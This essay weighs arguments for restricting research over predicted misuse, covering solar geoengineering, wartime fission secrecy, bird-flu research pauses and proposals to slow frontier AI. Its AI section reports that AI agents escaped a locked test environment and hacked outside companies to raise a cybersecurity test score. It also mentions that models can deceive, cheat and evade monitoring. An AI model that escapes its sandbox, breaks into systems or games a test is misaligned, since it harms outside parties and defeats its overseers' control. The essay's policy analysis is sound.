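Other Africans see the research as a foreign project. In *Degrees of deception*, Kpondzo and Aruna (2025) suggest that its promoters have turned to Africa to undermine the opposition there. In an article summarised in the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *Africa Is Not a Solar Geoengineering Test Site*, Chukwumerije Okereke and Nnimmo Bassey call experiments on the continent a grave injustice and object that actors in the North are driving the expansion of research in the South. The Degrees Initiative funds some of the scientists who defend the work,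 so they have an interest in its continuing. That is a reason to check their findings, but their wish to study their own climate is still their own.

Hosea Patrick, who studies African attitudes to the technology, found little familiarity with it and a good deal of suspicion of Western motives. He thinks the ministers' position is understandable, but he also thinks research must go on so that Africa is not left behind.

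Many of the governments most exposed to warming would therefore support a ban on deployment, but what the African ministers said does not show that they would support a ban on modelling. Commentators disagree about which ban the non-use campaign wants. Parson says its 2022 proposal would bar public funding for research, while a contributor to Legal Planet says it does not reject legitimate science and means only to stop public money for development. If rich countries used the ministers' statement to stop African scientists from modelling African rainfall, they would be claiming consent that the ministers did not give.

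### Defending a restriction openly

Immanuel Kant proposed in 1795 that a policy affecting other people's rights is unjust if it could succeed only while its principle stayed secret. The rules that keep some evidence from juries pass this test. Anyone can read them, jurors know that judges exclude some evidence, and a juror who might stand trial has reason to approve of them.

An open refusal to fund aerosol research also passes. A minister can announce that she expects governments to use the findings as an excuse for delay, and her refusal will still work just as well, though someone may ask why she doesn't promise not to delay. Secrecy about a few dangerous details can pass if the rule is public and outsiders can challenge how officials apply it. Hiding evidence that spraying looks safer than expected fails, as does publishing only the frightening simulations, because explaining either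 policy would reveal what it was meant to hide.

Kant warned that a policy can pass the publicity test and still be unjust, since the powerful often don't need to hide what they are doing. A rich country, for example, could openly block research that poor countries wanted. So it also matters whether the people affected could reasonably accept the explanation. Someone who stopped an engineering project could tell a farmer in the Sahel that the design would have helped a foreign government spray without her country's consent. But if they had stopped a study of Sahel rainfall because they feared what others might do to her rain, she could reply that the study might have warned her.

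## Whether restrictions on research work

The fifth premise of the predicted-misuse argument is that a restriction would prevent enough of the harm. A minister may have a good reason to refuse to fund aerosol research and still achieve nothing, because another country or a private company can do the work instead. If the work moves to less careful people, a restriction could add to the harm.

Suppose a project has a 1% chance of leading to misuse in a careful laboratory and a 3% chance in a careless one. A ban removes the risk if the project ends, but triples it if the project moves to the careless laboratory. The ban therefore lowers the risk only if the chance of the project moving is below a third. More generally, if moving makes the project r times as risky, that chance has to be below 1/r.

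### Szilard and the secret of fission

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began to worry in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction could power a bomb. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Szilard tried to stop physicists from publishing results that would show how to make one. In January 1939, he learned that uranium atoms could split. Whether this could start a chain reaction depended on how many neutrons each atom released, since there had to be enough to split further atoms. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" when Szilard asked him to keep such work secret.

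Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, saying that he would cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in mid-March Joliot's team published its finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons. The Columbia group had found the same thing, but Fermi reluctantly accepted the majority's decision to delay the group's papers. On 31 March Szilard's circle proposed a wider pact to the French. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to prove who had been first, but the journals would hold them back while laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark exchanged manuscripts. Leading British physicists backed the plan, and a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate.

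Joliot refused. He believed in open science, thought a bomb was many years away, and needed the credit to raise money for work on nuclear power. He also doubted that everyone would keep a pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. His team assumed that physicists everywhere were racing to do the same experiment, but only the Columbia group was. The belief that somebody else would publish anyway was therefore largely mistaken, and the two laboratories could have kept the result quiet for at least a while.

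In April the French published an estimate that each split atom released three to four neutrons. Weart finds that this led scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, which began official research. Joliot's refusal probably brought those programmes forward, though everyone already knew about fission and someone else would have counted the neutrons eventually.

American physicists imposed secrecy in 1940. Fermi withheld a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a promising material for a reactor. Louis Turner of Princeton delayed a paper that unwittingly described the easiest route to a bomb, through plutonium. In June, Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists, who held back the sensitive ones.

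Weart thinks withholding Fermi's carbon measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war, because German scientists wrongly rejected carbon and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) gives a good reason to doubt this. German graphite really was unsuitable, because it contained too much boron. A German physicist detected the boron in 1941, but the army concluded that making purer carbon was practically impossible. The Americans managed it partly because they found an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania. Werner Heisenberg had also predicted in 1939 almost exactly the value that Fermi later withheld, so publishing it would probably have helped Germany very little.

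Withholding research from publication can also reveal that the research exists. According to Scientific Russia, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed in 1942 that nuclear papers had stopped appearing in foreign journals. He concluded that the West was building a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging him to build one too. It is unclear whether Stalin saw the letter, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov*, and Soviet intelligence had its own evidence of the Western work.

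Szilard restricted publication but not research, which continued inside the American bomb project. The secrecy did not push the work into other hands, because Germany and the Soviet Union already had their own physicists. At most it slowed them down, but even a short delay could have been decisive, since the Allies only needed to keep Germany from having a bomb until it lost the war.

### Bird flu and the pauses that followed

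In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. More than half of the people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died. In December a board that advises the US government on biosecurity asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. But nobody had a workable way to send those details only to the scientists who needed them. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication. The board reversed its advice in March after seeing revised papers, and both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

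The request delayed publication by a few months. No known attack has used the findings since, which is mildly reassuring but is weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster.

The researchers' own year-long pause on the experiments, which began in January 2012, achieved more. During that year the US government issued a general policy for overseeing dangerous biological research and worked on rules for funding experiments like Fouchier's. In October 2014 the government paused funding for work that might make flu and certain coronaviruses more dangerous. It lifted that pause in December 2017, when it introduced case-by-case review. After both pauses, the work resumed under stricter rules.

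President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for gain-of-function research in May 2025 and gave officials 120 days to produce a new policy (Axios, *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research*, 2025). In September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed with no policy, and reported signs that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) was still funding risky work on viruses.

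The U.S. Government finally issued the new rules in July 2026, in its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). They ban federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful in any of seven ways and could have serious consequences for society. The ban includes creating mirror organisms. An independent body must review projects that might fall under the ban, and scientists whose work unexpectedly does so must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

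The policy partly addresses displacement. Universities that take federal money for life sciences must also report dangerous work that others fund. But the government only "strongly encouraged" institutions without federal funding to adopt similar checks, and it acknowledged that stopping all such research in the United States would take new legislation. The government also barred federal funding for life sciences research in countries of concern, so it can't pay for dangerous experiments there, but it also can't use funding to impose safety conditions on them.

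The American Society for Microbiology objects that the banned categories are broad enough to weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP News that he would rather pay for safer facilities and training (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). If the society is right, the ban will stop some research that would protect people from a dangerous virus, whoever makes it.

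Much of the case for the ban concerns accidents. When Trump signed the order, the NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, warned that a virus might leak from a laboratory and cause a pandemic. A ban could prevent such a leak even if nobody would have misused the research, so its success would not by itself support restricting research because of predicted misuse.

### What the geoengineering restrictions have stopped

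In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed that no geoengineering that might affect biodiversity should take place until there was an adequate scientific basis for it. They exempted small studies in a controlled setting. Fuhr (2017), in *Governance for a Ban on Geoengineering*, calls this a de facto moratorium and wants a proper ban on outdoor tests and deployment, with an international body to enforce it. A legal researcher replied beneath her article that the decision only "invites" governments to consider its guidance, and that in 2016 the same governments called for more research.

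The researcher's reading is closer to the text, and the United States never joined the convention anyway. Ocean fertilisation also suggests that such decisions are weak. Governments agreed in 2008 to discourage private companies from adding iron to the sea, as Möller recounts in *Geoengineering and Public Policy*, but iron was still released off western Canada in 2012. Weak rules can also hinder new ones. When Switzerland proposed a UN assessment of geoengineering in 2019, the European Union and Bolivia worried that a new process would undermine the existing decisions.

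Environmental groups cited the 2010 decision in a letter to Britain's climate minister opposing the SPICE balloon experiment. Winsberg thinks the project had so many other problems, including doubts about the safety of its equipment, that it would probably have stopped without the letter.

Harvard's SCoPEx experiment ended similarly. The researchers hoped to eventually release a small amount of mineral dust from a high-altitude balloon and measure how it behaved. In 2021 they planned a flight in northern Sweden to test the equipment without releasing any dust, but they cancelled it after representatives of the indigenous Saami people asked them to. Harvard ended the project in 2024 without having made the measurements.

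In 2022, the year after the Swedish cancellation, an American start-up called Make Sunsets released balloons containing sulfur dioxide in Mexico without asking the government, and sold "cooling credits" to pay for more. Mexico announced that it would ban such experiments, and the company moved its launches to the United States. This is not clear evidence of displacement, because Make Sunsets did not take over Harvard's research and would probably have launched its balloons anyway. But the protests that stopped Harvard's scientists, who were willing to consult people, had no effect on Make Sunsets, which was unwilling to do so.

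The two cancellations delayed particular experiments but did not slow the field for long. Research has grown since, and ARIA is now willing to fund outdoor experiments. Stardust, a company founded in Israel that is developing its own reflective particle, raised $60 million in 2025 and has received most of the private money in the field.

The international non-use agreement that academics proposed in 2022 was much broader. Governments that joined would not fund development of the technology, grant patents on it, or ever deploy it. They would also ban outdoor experiments on their territory and oppose the technology as a policy option in international bodies. The ban on patents is a sensible precaution against displacement, because it would make the work less profitable for companies. But companies might keep their methods secret instead, and a government that wanted the technology could stay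 out of the agreement. No such treaty exists yet, so nobody knows how many governments would join.

### Banning deployment, requiring disclosure and approving stages

A ban on deployment alone is the easiest of these restrictions to enforce, because nobody could hide millions of tonnes of sulfur from satellites, while a government could run climate models in secret for years. The ban would also leave potential victims free to study what spraying would do to them. But it would not stop politicians from citing the research as a reason to delay emissions cuts, and a desperate government might break it.

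Public funding with disclosure rules is better suited to the fear of biased or secret results. Its usual weakness is that private companies can ignore rules attached to public grants. Drawing on the new American policy on pathogens, a public funder of geoengineering research could partly fix this by requiring every university it supports to report all its work on the subject, including work that companies pay for. That would still miss a firm with its own laboratories, which only a general law could reach. An American law already requires anyone who tries to modify the weather to report it, but does not require them to get permission.

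Stage-by-stage approval, which Callies proposed for geoengineering, would do more to stop a project from gaining momentum. A panel could let modellers study the monsoon but refuse to let an engineer test a sprayer. This approach restrains only people who need the panel's permission, and only if the panel has the power to refuse.

These measures would do little to keep governments from relaxing as soon as they hear about a remedy. Someone who thinks this is the main danger has more reason to want the research postponed altogether.

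### Halstead's case for waiting

In *Stratospheric aerosol injection research and existential risk* (2018), John Halstead made a tentative case for research focused on security. He later changed his mind and argued in *The case for delaying solar geoengineering research* that serious work should wait until about the middle of the century.

Halstead argued that spraying would affect the weather nearly everywhere, and that countries would blame it for droughts and floods whether or not it had caused them. All the major powers would therefore have to agree to it, and he thought they would do so only when warming was hurting all of them badly, probably at 3 to 4°C. Russia, for instance, might gain from milder warming. Even on the highest emissions path he considered, 4°C was at least fifty years away, so he expected nobody to use the technology before about 2070. Research could then begin around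 2050 and still leave twenty years to prepare. In his view, starting earlier would risk weakening emissions cuts and discovering more dangerous ways to alter the climate, for no benefit.

One reader objected that governance doesn't improve just because time passes. Countries created the League of Nations and the United Nations after world wars, and a working geoengineering technology might likewise push them to cooperate. Halstead answered that he wasn't counting on governance to improve by itself. He hoped emissions cuts would make the technology unnecessary, and worried that research could derail them.

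His case therefore depends heavily on his prediction that no country will spray without the others' agreement. He may be right that a government would hesitate to anger China or the United States. But a country with many thousands of people dying in heatwaves might not wait until Russia was suffering too, and the world could pass 2°C before 2050. If that country sprayed in 2045, it would have to rely on the science that existed when the research stopped.

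Halstead's argument also works only if nearly everyone waits. If universities stopped until 2050 while companies and armed forces carried on, the public would know less in 2050 and those who wanted to deploy would know more. His argument is more convincing as advice to a foundation choosing what to fund this year than as a rule for everyone.

### Hofbauer on deciding without agreed values

People who disagree about these measures often disagree about values as well as facts. One government may care most about preventing deaths from heat, another about not imposing droughts on anyone, and more climate modelling won't settle which matters more. Hofbauer (2023), in *Normative Uncertainty in Solar Climate Engineering Research Governance*, argues that the precautionary principle deals only with uncertainty about facts. Some philosophers think a person who is unsure which moral theory is true should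 choose the act that does best on average across the theories, weighting each by its probability. Hofbauer thinks this can't work for a global decision, because policymakers have to answer to people with different interests and claims.

He proposes judging the decision by how people reach it. Affected communities should take part as equals through representatives, and the process should account for the unequal power left by colonial history. Small representative groups of citizens could discuss the research with experts, and the rules could change as people learned more. He would set some limits, such as excluding aims based on racism or imperial power. He also cites a warning from Olúfémi Táíwò and Shuchi Talati that Western researchers who call for a ban may themselves be deciding for everyone else.

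A fair process might make a restriction more effective, since people are more likely to obey rules they helped to make. But Hofbauer's proposal leaves open what should happen to the research during the process, which could take decades. Möller also objects that nobody knows exactly who the public is for a technology that affects the whole planet. Asking people about the technology also introduces the idea to many who had never heard of it. And a state that rejected the process could go ahead with the research anyway, so fairness doesn't remove the danger of displacement.

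### When a delay is worth having

A restriction that can't stop research for good may still postpone it. Whether that helps depends on what changes in the meantime. Suppose misuse would do 100 units of harm, and a ten-year delay would lower its probability from 30% to 20% because countries would sign a treaty on deployment. The delay then prevents 10 units of expected harm. If people also lose 2 units of benefit for every year they go without the research, it costs 20 and isn't worth it. In general, a delay is worth having when

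H(m₀ − m₁) > bT,

where H is the harm from misuse, m₀ and m₁ are its probabilities without and with the delay, b is the yearly benefit lost, and T is the length of the delay in years. If the world would be no better prepared at the end, m₁ equals m₀ and the delay merely puts off the danger, along with the benefits.

The bird flu pause looks worthwhile on this test, because a year was enough for governments to write better rules and scientists lost little by waiting. For geoengineering, Halstead in effect claims that b is close to zero until 2050, so even a small fall in the risk would justify the delay. That is plausible for a sprayer nobody should use yet, but much less so for studies of regional rainfall, which could help countries negotiate a treaty.

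Past delays in geoengineering have done little to lower m₁. Sixteen years after the 2010 decision, governments still have no binding agreement on deployment. Anyone who proposes another pause should say what governments will do with the time, such as negotiating that agreement or building a system to detect spraying, and set a date for checking whether they have done it.

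## What the dispute implies for slowing frontier AI research

People also disagree about whether to restrict frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some want companies to build new models more slowly, or to stop at a certain level of ability. Others want to limit who may see or use a model once it exists. The five premises of the predicted-misuse argument apply to both proposals, but AI research differs from geoengineering research in ways that affect how plausible the premises are.

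### How AI differs from geoengineering

Governments would have much less time to step in between research and use with AI than with solar geoengineering. A study of sulfur droplets can't cool the planet until someone builds and flies aircraft to spray them, but a trained AI model can write software or look for security flaws as soon as its developers finish training it.

A model is also easy to copy. It is a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run it. A company that has published the weights can't take them back.

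Lock-in is also a much more immediate worry for AI than for solar geoengineering, because AI earns money right away. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put annualized revenue in November at $81 billion for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and about $70 billion for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Anthropic thus takes in more in two days than all the funding SRM360 could trace for solar geoengineering work through 2025.

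Finally, some of the feared harms could happen without anyone misusing the research. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they did this to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Nobody had told them to attack those companies. AI research might also harm the systems themselves. Butlin and Lappas (2025) warn in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* that developers could accidentally create conscious systems, and that large numbers of these might suffer.

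A developer who fears losing control of its own model doesn't need the first or third premise, since the harm would come directly from what it built. Predictions about other people's wrongdoing matter for the other dangers, such as criminals using a model to attack hospitals or a rival company cutting corners to catch up.

### Proposals to slow down or set limits

In October 2025 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, the political strategist Steve Bannon and others called for a ban on developing superintelligence, which Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes as AI vastly more capable than humans. They want the ban to last until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists,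 faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, later proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* reported in July 2026.

OpenAI's leaders used to think that stopping the development of superintelligence was close to hopeless. In 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition is useful but that humanity must keep control of its own future.

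The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen if they didn't.

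They suggested measuring progress by perplexity. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text. Perplexity measures how well it does this, and a lower figure means better predictions. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the measure a few days earlier and published the company's figures.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures in return and offered to collaborate, but he objected to relying on this measure alone. It misses what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, when the model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, are almost equal on the measure, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal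 scale of general ability. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 137 on that scale, while o3 scores 149, so a limit based on prediction would have stopped the less capable model first.

Kaplan also thinks a company could easily make its figure look worse without weakening its model. If the limit covered only the first stage of training, companies would put more effort into the second, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. He would also track how capable finished models are, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

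### Who is expected to act wrongly

Opponents of geoengineering research have to guess how politicians will behave, but for AI, much of the evidence for the first premise comes from the people whose behaviour is in question. In July 2026, leading figures at several AI companies signed a joint statement asking for the means to slow down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that they acknowledged that AI's abilities could advance faster than anyone's understanding or control, and that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Pachocki wrote that no company had solved the problem well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

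These statements are fairly good evidence that developers will go too fast without rules. They could be self-serving, since a company may exaggerate the power of its product to impress investors. But a company that admits its industry can't restrain itself also invites regulation, which most companies try to avoid.

The third premise allows planning around a rival's recklessness. But a chief executive who says that "the industry" will never slow down is partly predicting his own decisions, as the fossil-fuel executive does in Clark's example.

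### What a slowdown would give up

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) lists other hoped-for benefits, including new materials, better climate models and personal tuition for students around the world. If such predictions are even partly right, people will die because of a slowdown, and most of them will have had no say in it. That is a serious problem for the fourth premise, although a slowdown doesn't hide existing knowledge from them.

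As a rough illustration, suppose AI would soon prevent 1% of the about 60 million deaths that occur each year, and slowing down postpones this by a year. The delay would then lead to 600,000 deaths that AI would have prevented. With about 8 billion people alive, slowing down would save as many lives as were lost to the delay, on average, if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by 0.0075 percentage points, or about 1 in 13,000. If AI would prevent 10% of deaths, the reduction would have to be ten times larger, which is still less than 1 in 1,000.

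By this arithmetic, almost any delay that lowers the risk looks worthwhile. Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 would not have lowered it, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers have something to study, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His reasoning also implies that a pause is useful only while researchers can keep working with capable models, so a ban that took those models away would waste some of the time it gained.

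A slowdown would also do less harm than losing AI altogether, because doctors and scientists could keep using existing models. OpenAI itself wrote in 2025 that there was an immense gap between what AI could do and how most people were using it. Closing that gap might provide much of the benefit without more powerful models.

### "Less careful people will build it anyway"

The best-known defence of building frontier AI in spite of the danger is that others will build it anyway, so careful developers had better be in front. It closely resembles the Arm the Future argument for geoengineering research. Written in the same nine steps, it runs:

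1. It would be best for everyone to develop powerful AI slowly and carefully.
2. So far, developers have done little to slow down.
3. There is little reason to think that this will change soon.
4. So the world will probably have to choose between a careless developer leading and a careful one leading.
5. Both are dangerous.
6. A careful leader is less dangerous.
7. So if we have to choose, we should choose the careful leader.
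8. Careful developers can't lead later unless they build frontier models now.
9. So they should build them now.

Both arguments predict that others will keep behaving badly. Geoengineering researchers mostly don't produce the emissions that worry them, but a company making the AI argument is one of the developers in step 2, so it is partly responsible for the behavior it predicts.

Gardiner's objection that step 4 treats the emergency as fixed is stronger for AI research than for geoengineering. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that Anthropic's racing leads others to race as well. Step 4 also leaves out a third possibility, that laws or agreements restrain everyone. The companies now say they want this.

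Step 6 depends heavily on how much safer the careful developer would be. Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's standards are badly inadequate. If he is right, having Anthropic in front makes the world only a little safer, while speeding up the race.

Amodei's account weakens step 8. He says a company has more influence on others when it leads, but still has some when it doesn't. A careful developer could therefore stay slightly behind the leader and give up only part of its influence. It could also leave the race and spend its money on safety research that everyone can use.

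The arguments differ most at step 9. A scientist who studies aerosol injection is preparing for something she can hope nobody ever does, whereas a company that trains the most capable model in the world is already doing what it fears others will do. Gardiner's parable of the family preparing for climate chaos therefore fits AI rather badly, because the family doesn't start fighting until the chaos arrives.

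### Carlsmith's numbers

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in his own name. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, questions the common belief that rivals in an AI race must always do better by rushing. He imagines two countries. If yours builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of human extinction. If the other country builds it first, the chance is 60%. If neither rushes, it falls to 10%. Assuming that your country wins whenever it rushes, the risk of extinction is:

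| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 10% | 60% |
| You rush | 50% | 50% |

Rushing is a little safer against a rival who rushes, but far more dangerous against one who would have held back. If p is the probability that the rival rushes, holding back carries a risk of 10 + 50p per cent. Rushing is safer only when

10 + 50p > 50,

so when p is above 0.8. If rushing against a rushing rival gave you only an even chance of winning, the risk in the bottom right corner would be 55%, and p would have to be above about 0.89.

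These thresholds account only for the risk of extinction. A government that badly wanted to avoid living under its rival's rule would rush at a lower p, and one that didn't believe in the danger would rush whatever its rival did. Still, the numbers show how confident someone has to be before "they will build it anyway" becomes a reason to build it first. As in the case of George's job in the weapons laboratory, the people who most want to go ahead have a motive to overestimate that probability.

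Carlsmith adds that the prediction can be self-fulfilling. If each side announces that the other will certainly cheat, both will rush, even though each would have held back if it had expected the other to do so. This is less of a problem for geoengineering, because a country's emissions depend much less on what it expects its rivals to do.

### The companies' best answer

Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that careful practices are compatible with commercial success and so pressures its competitors to adopt them. He denies that the strategy is to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. Anthropic publishes safety methods that others can copy. Amodei also asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says that after a few people do this, those companies almost always become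 more interested in the practice.

This is a better argument than the nine steps because it doesn't assume that rivals' behaviour is fixed. Outsiders could also check one of its claims by looking at whether other companies adopted particular safeguards after Anthropic did. Even if they did, Anthropic would still have to show that those safeguards reduced the risk by more than the faster race increased it. Amodei, who is not a neutral judge, believes his company's record supports the strategy overall, though he admits to many mistakes.

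Another good answer is that safety researchers need access to very capable models. Geoengineering researchers can learn a lot from simulations and volcanoes, but nobody can find out how a powerful model behaves without having one. This is a reason for somebody careful to work near the frontier, but a much weaker reason to push it forward, since there is still plenty to study in today's models.

### Whether each side predicts consistently

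AI companies have trouble meeting Clark's demand for consistent predictions about other people. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Yet he proposes that rival companies, and eventually the United States and China, coordinate on how fast to develop AI. It is not obvious why China would keep to an agreed pace if it can't be trusted to observe a pause.

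He reasonably replies that a mild slowdown requires less of each side than a pause, so each has less to gain by cheating. He also wants the United States to keep its lead by restricting exports to China during the talks. To avoid relying on promises, he wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. That would work much better among American companies than between governments, since China is unlikely to let foreign inspectors into its laboratories.

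Altman and Brockman have changed their minds since 2023, but their new position doesn't necessarily contradict their old one. Limits that loosen over time are different from a complete stop, and OpenAI has since seen its own agents break out of a test. But the difficulties they listed in 2023, including falling costs and a growing number of developers, remain, and they don't explain in their new proposal how an agreement would overcome them.

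Those who want a ban on superintelligence also need consistent predictions. They expect companies to be reckless but governments to enforce a worldwide prohibition, even though those governments want the same technology for their armed forces. They can reply that forbidding something is easier than managing it well, particularly while frontier AI depends on a few suppliers of specialised chips. Carlsmith agrees that this supply chain gives governments leverage. The AI Futures Project has a more specific problem because it wants both to delay superintelligence and to spread power over AI across more companies and countries. Spreading power would protect people from a single dominant developer, but each additional developer could break an agreement to delay.

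### Money and judgement

A company with billions in revenue has an obvious motive to decide that building AI is its duty. It may also have a motive to call for a slowdown, if it is ahead and the rules would hold back its rivals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. But he notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed that everyone slow down, and he objects to letting the industry police itself. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) said Amodei's earlier call for mandatory testing was likely to draw a similar accusation, that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance.

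In Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI welcomed some of OpenAI's policy ideas in April but pointed to a political fund, supported by OpenAI executives, that campaigns for policies the industry likes. Comparing a company's proposals with its lobbying in this way is the test for creative myopia that Gardiner's work suggests. A company that wants limits on superintelligence for humanity's sake should also support the laws that would make those limits binding.

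Sacrifices are better evidence of an AI company's sincerity than essays. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, credits it with accepting a further disadvantage by publishing figures that show its competitors where it stands. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic has also delayed training. These acts suggest that the companies' concern is at least partly genuine. But the sacrifices are small next to the companies' revenue, and OpenAI's pause followed an embarrassing failure that might have forced it to pause anyway.

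Amodei could still be right both that the world should slow down and that a company like his should stay in the lead, even if he earns a fortune from the second belief. His embedded evaluators could independently check his estimates if the companies did not choose them.

### Telling governments that AI will decide who holds power

Companies also affect the race by what they say about it. After a February 2025 summit in Paris, Anthropic's *Paris AI Summit* urged democracies to keep their lead in AI and warned that time was short. Amodei similarly wrote in January 2026 that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast coming changes*.

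Such statements are a possible attention hazard. Chinese officials can read them as easily as American officials can, and a government that hears its rival's leading company call AI the key to global power has a reason to spend more on it. The effect on Carlsmith's table depends on the warning. Companies often warn in the same essay that AI might kill everyone, which makes holding back look better to both sides, and that the winner will dominate the loser, which makes rushing look better.

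Nobody has measured how much these statements contribute. Governments would have noticed AI without them, since chatbots have reached more people than any chief executive's essay. Talk of strategic power may mainly affect the timing and tone of governments' interest, as American warnings about biological weapons may have affected al-Qaeda's. A company that wants both countries to slow down should probably spend less effort telling one of them that it must win.

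### Whether a limit would hold

A company that slows down alone may lose its place to others. Carlsmith calls one version of slowing down alone "burning a lead", in which a developer that is ahead uses its lead to work on safety. The developer gains only as much time as it was ahead. A wider agreement would work better, but American companies may not be free to make one.

Amodei published his first essay on slowing down on 12 September 2026, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies had illegally agreed to compete less, and that this made the subscriptions worth less than they would otherwise have been. They object to the companies taking what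 they call the "shortcut" of slowing down together, but not to a company slowing down by itself. They also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government to permit such discussions. Altman has said that a slowdown must not feel like collusion or like companies capturing their regulators, according to The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn*. Whatever the court decides, the suit complicates the fifth premise because the more effective form of restraint, in which all companies take part, might be illegal. A company can lawfully hold back on its own, but others can easily undercut it. A law binding every developer in a country would avoid both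 problems there.

Falling costs limit how long any cap on AI could last. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that the cost of a given level of AI ability had been falling about 40-fold a year. At that rate, something that costs $40 million today would cost $1 million next year and $25,000 the year after. A limit enforced through a handful of rich companies would then have to cover many poorer ones. A cap can therefore delay a particular ability but probably can't prevent it permanently, so its supporters need a plan for using the delay.

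### Restricting who may use a model

In April 2026 Anthropic finished Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at hacking. The company gave it only to selected organisations so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software. The predicted wrongdoers were criminals and hostile states, and few people would dispute that some of them would have misused the model if the company had sold it to everyone.

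In an outside review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The gain in finding flaws was less clear. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to the company's announcement, the model's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model.

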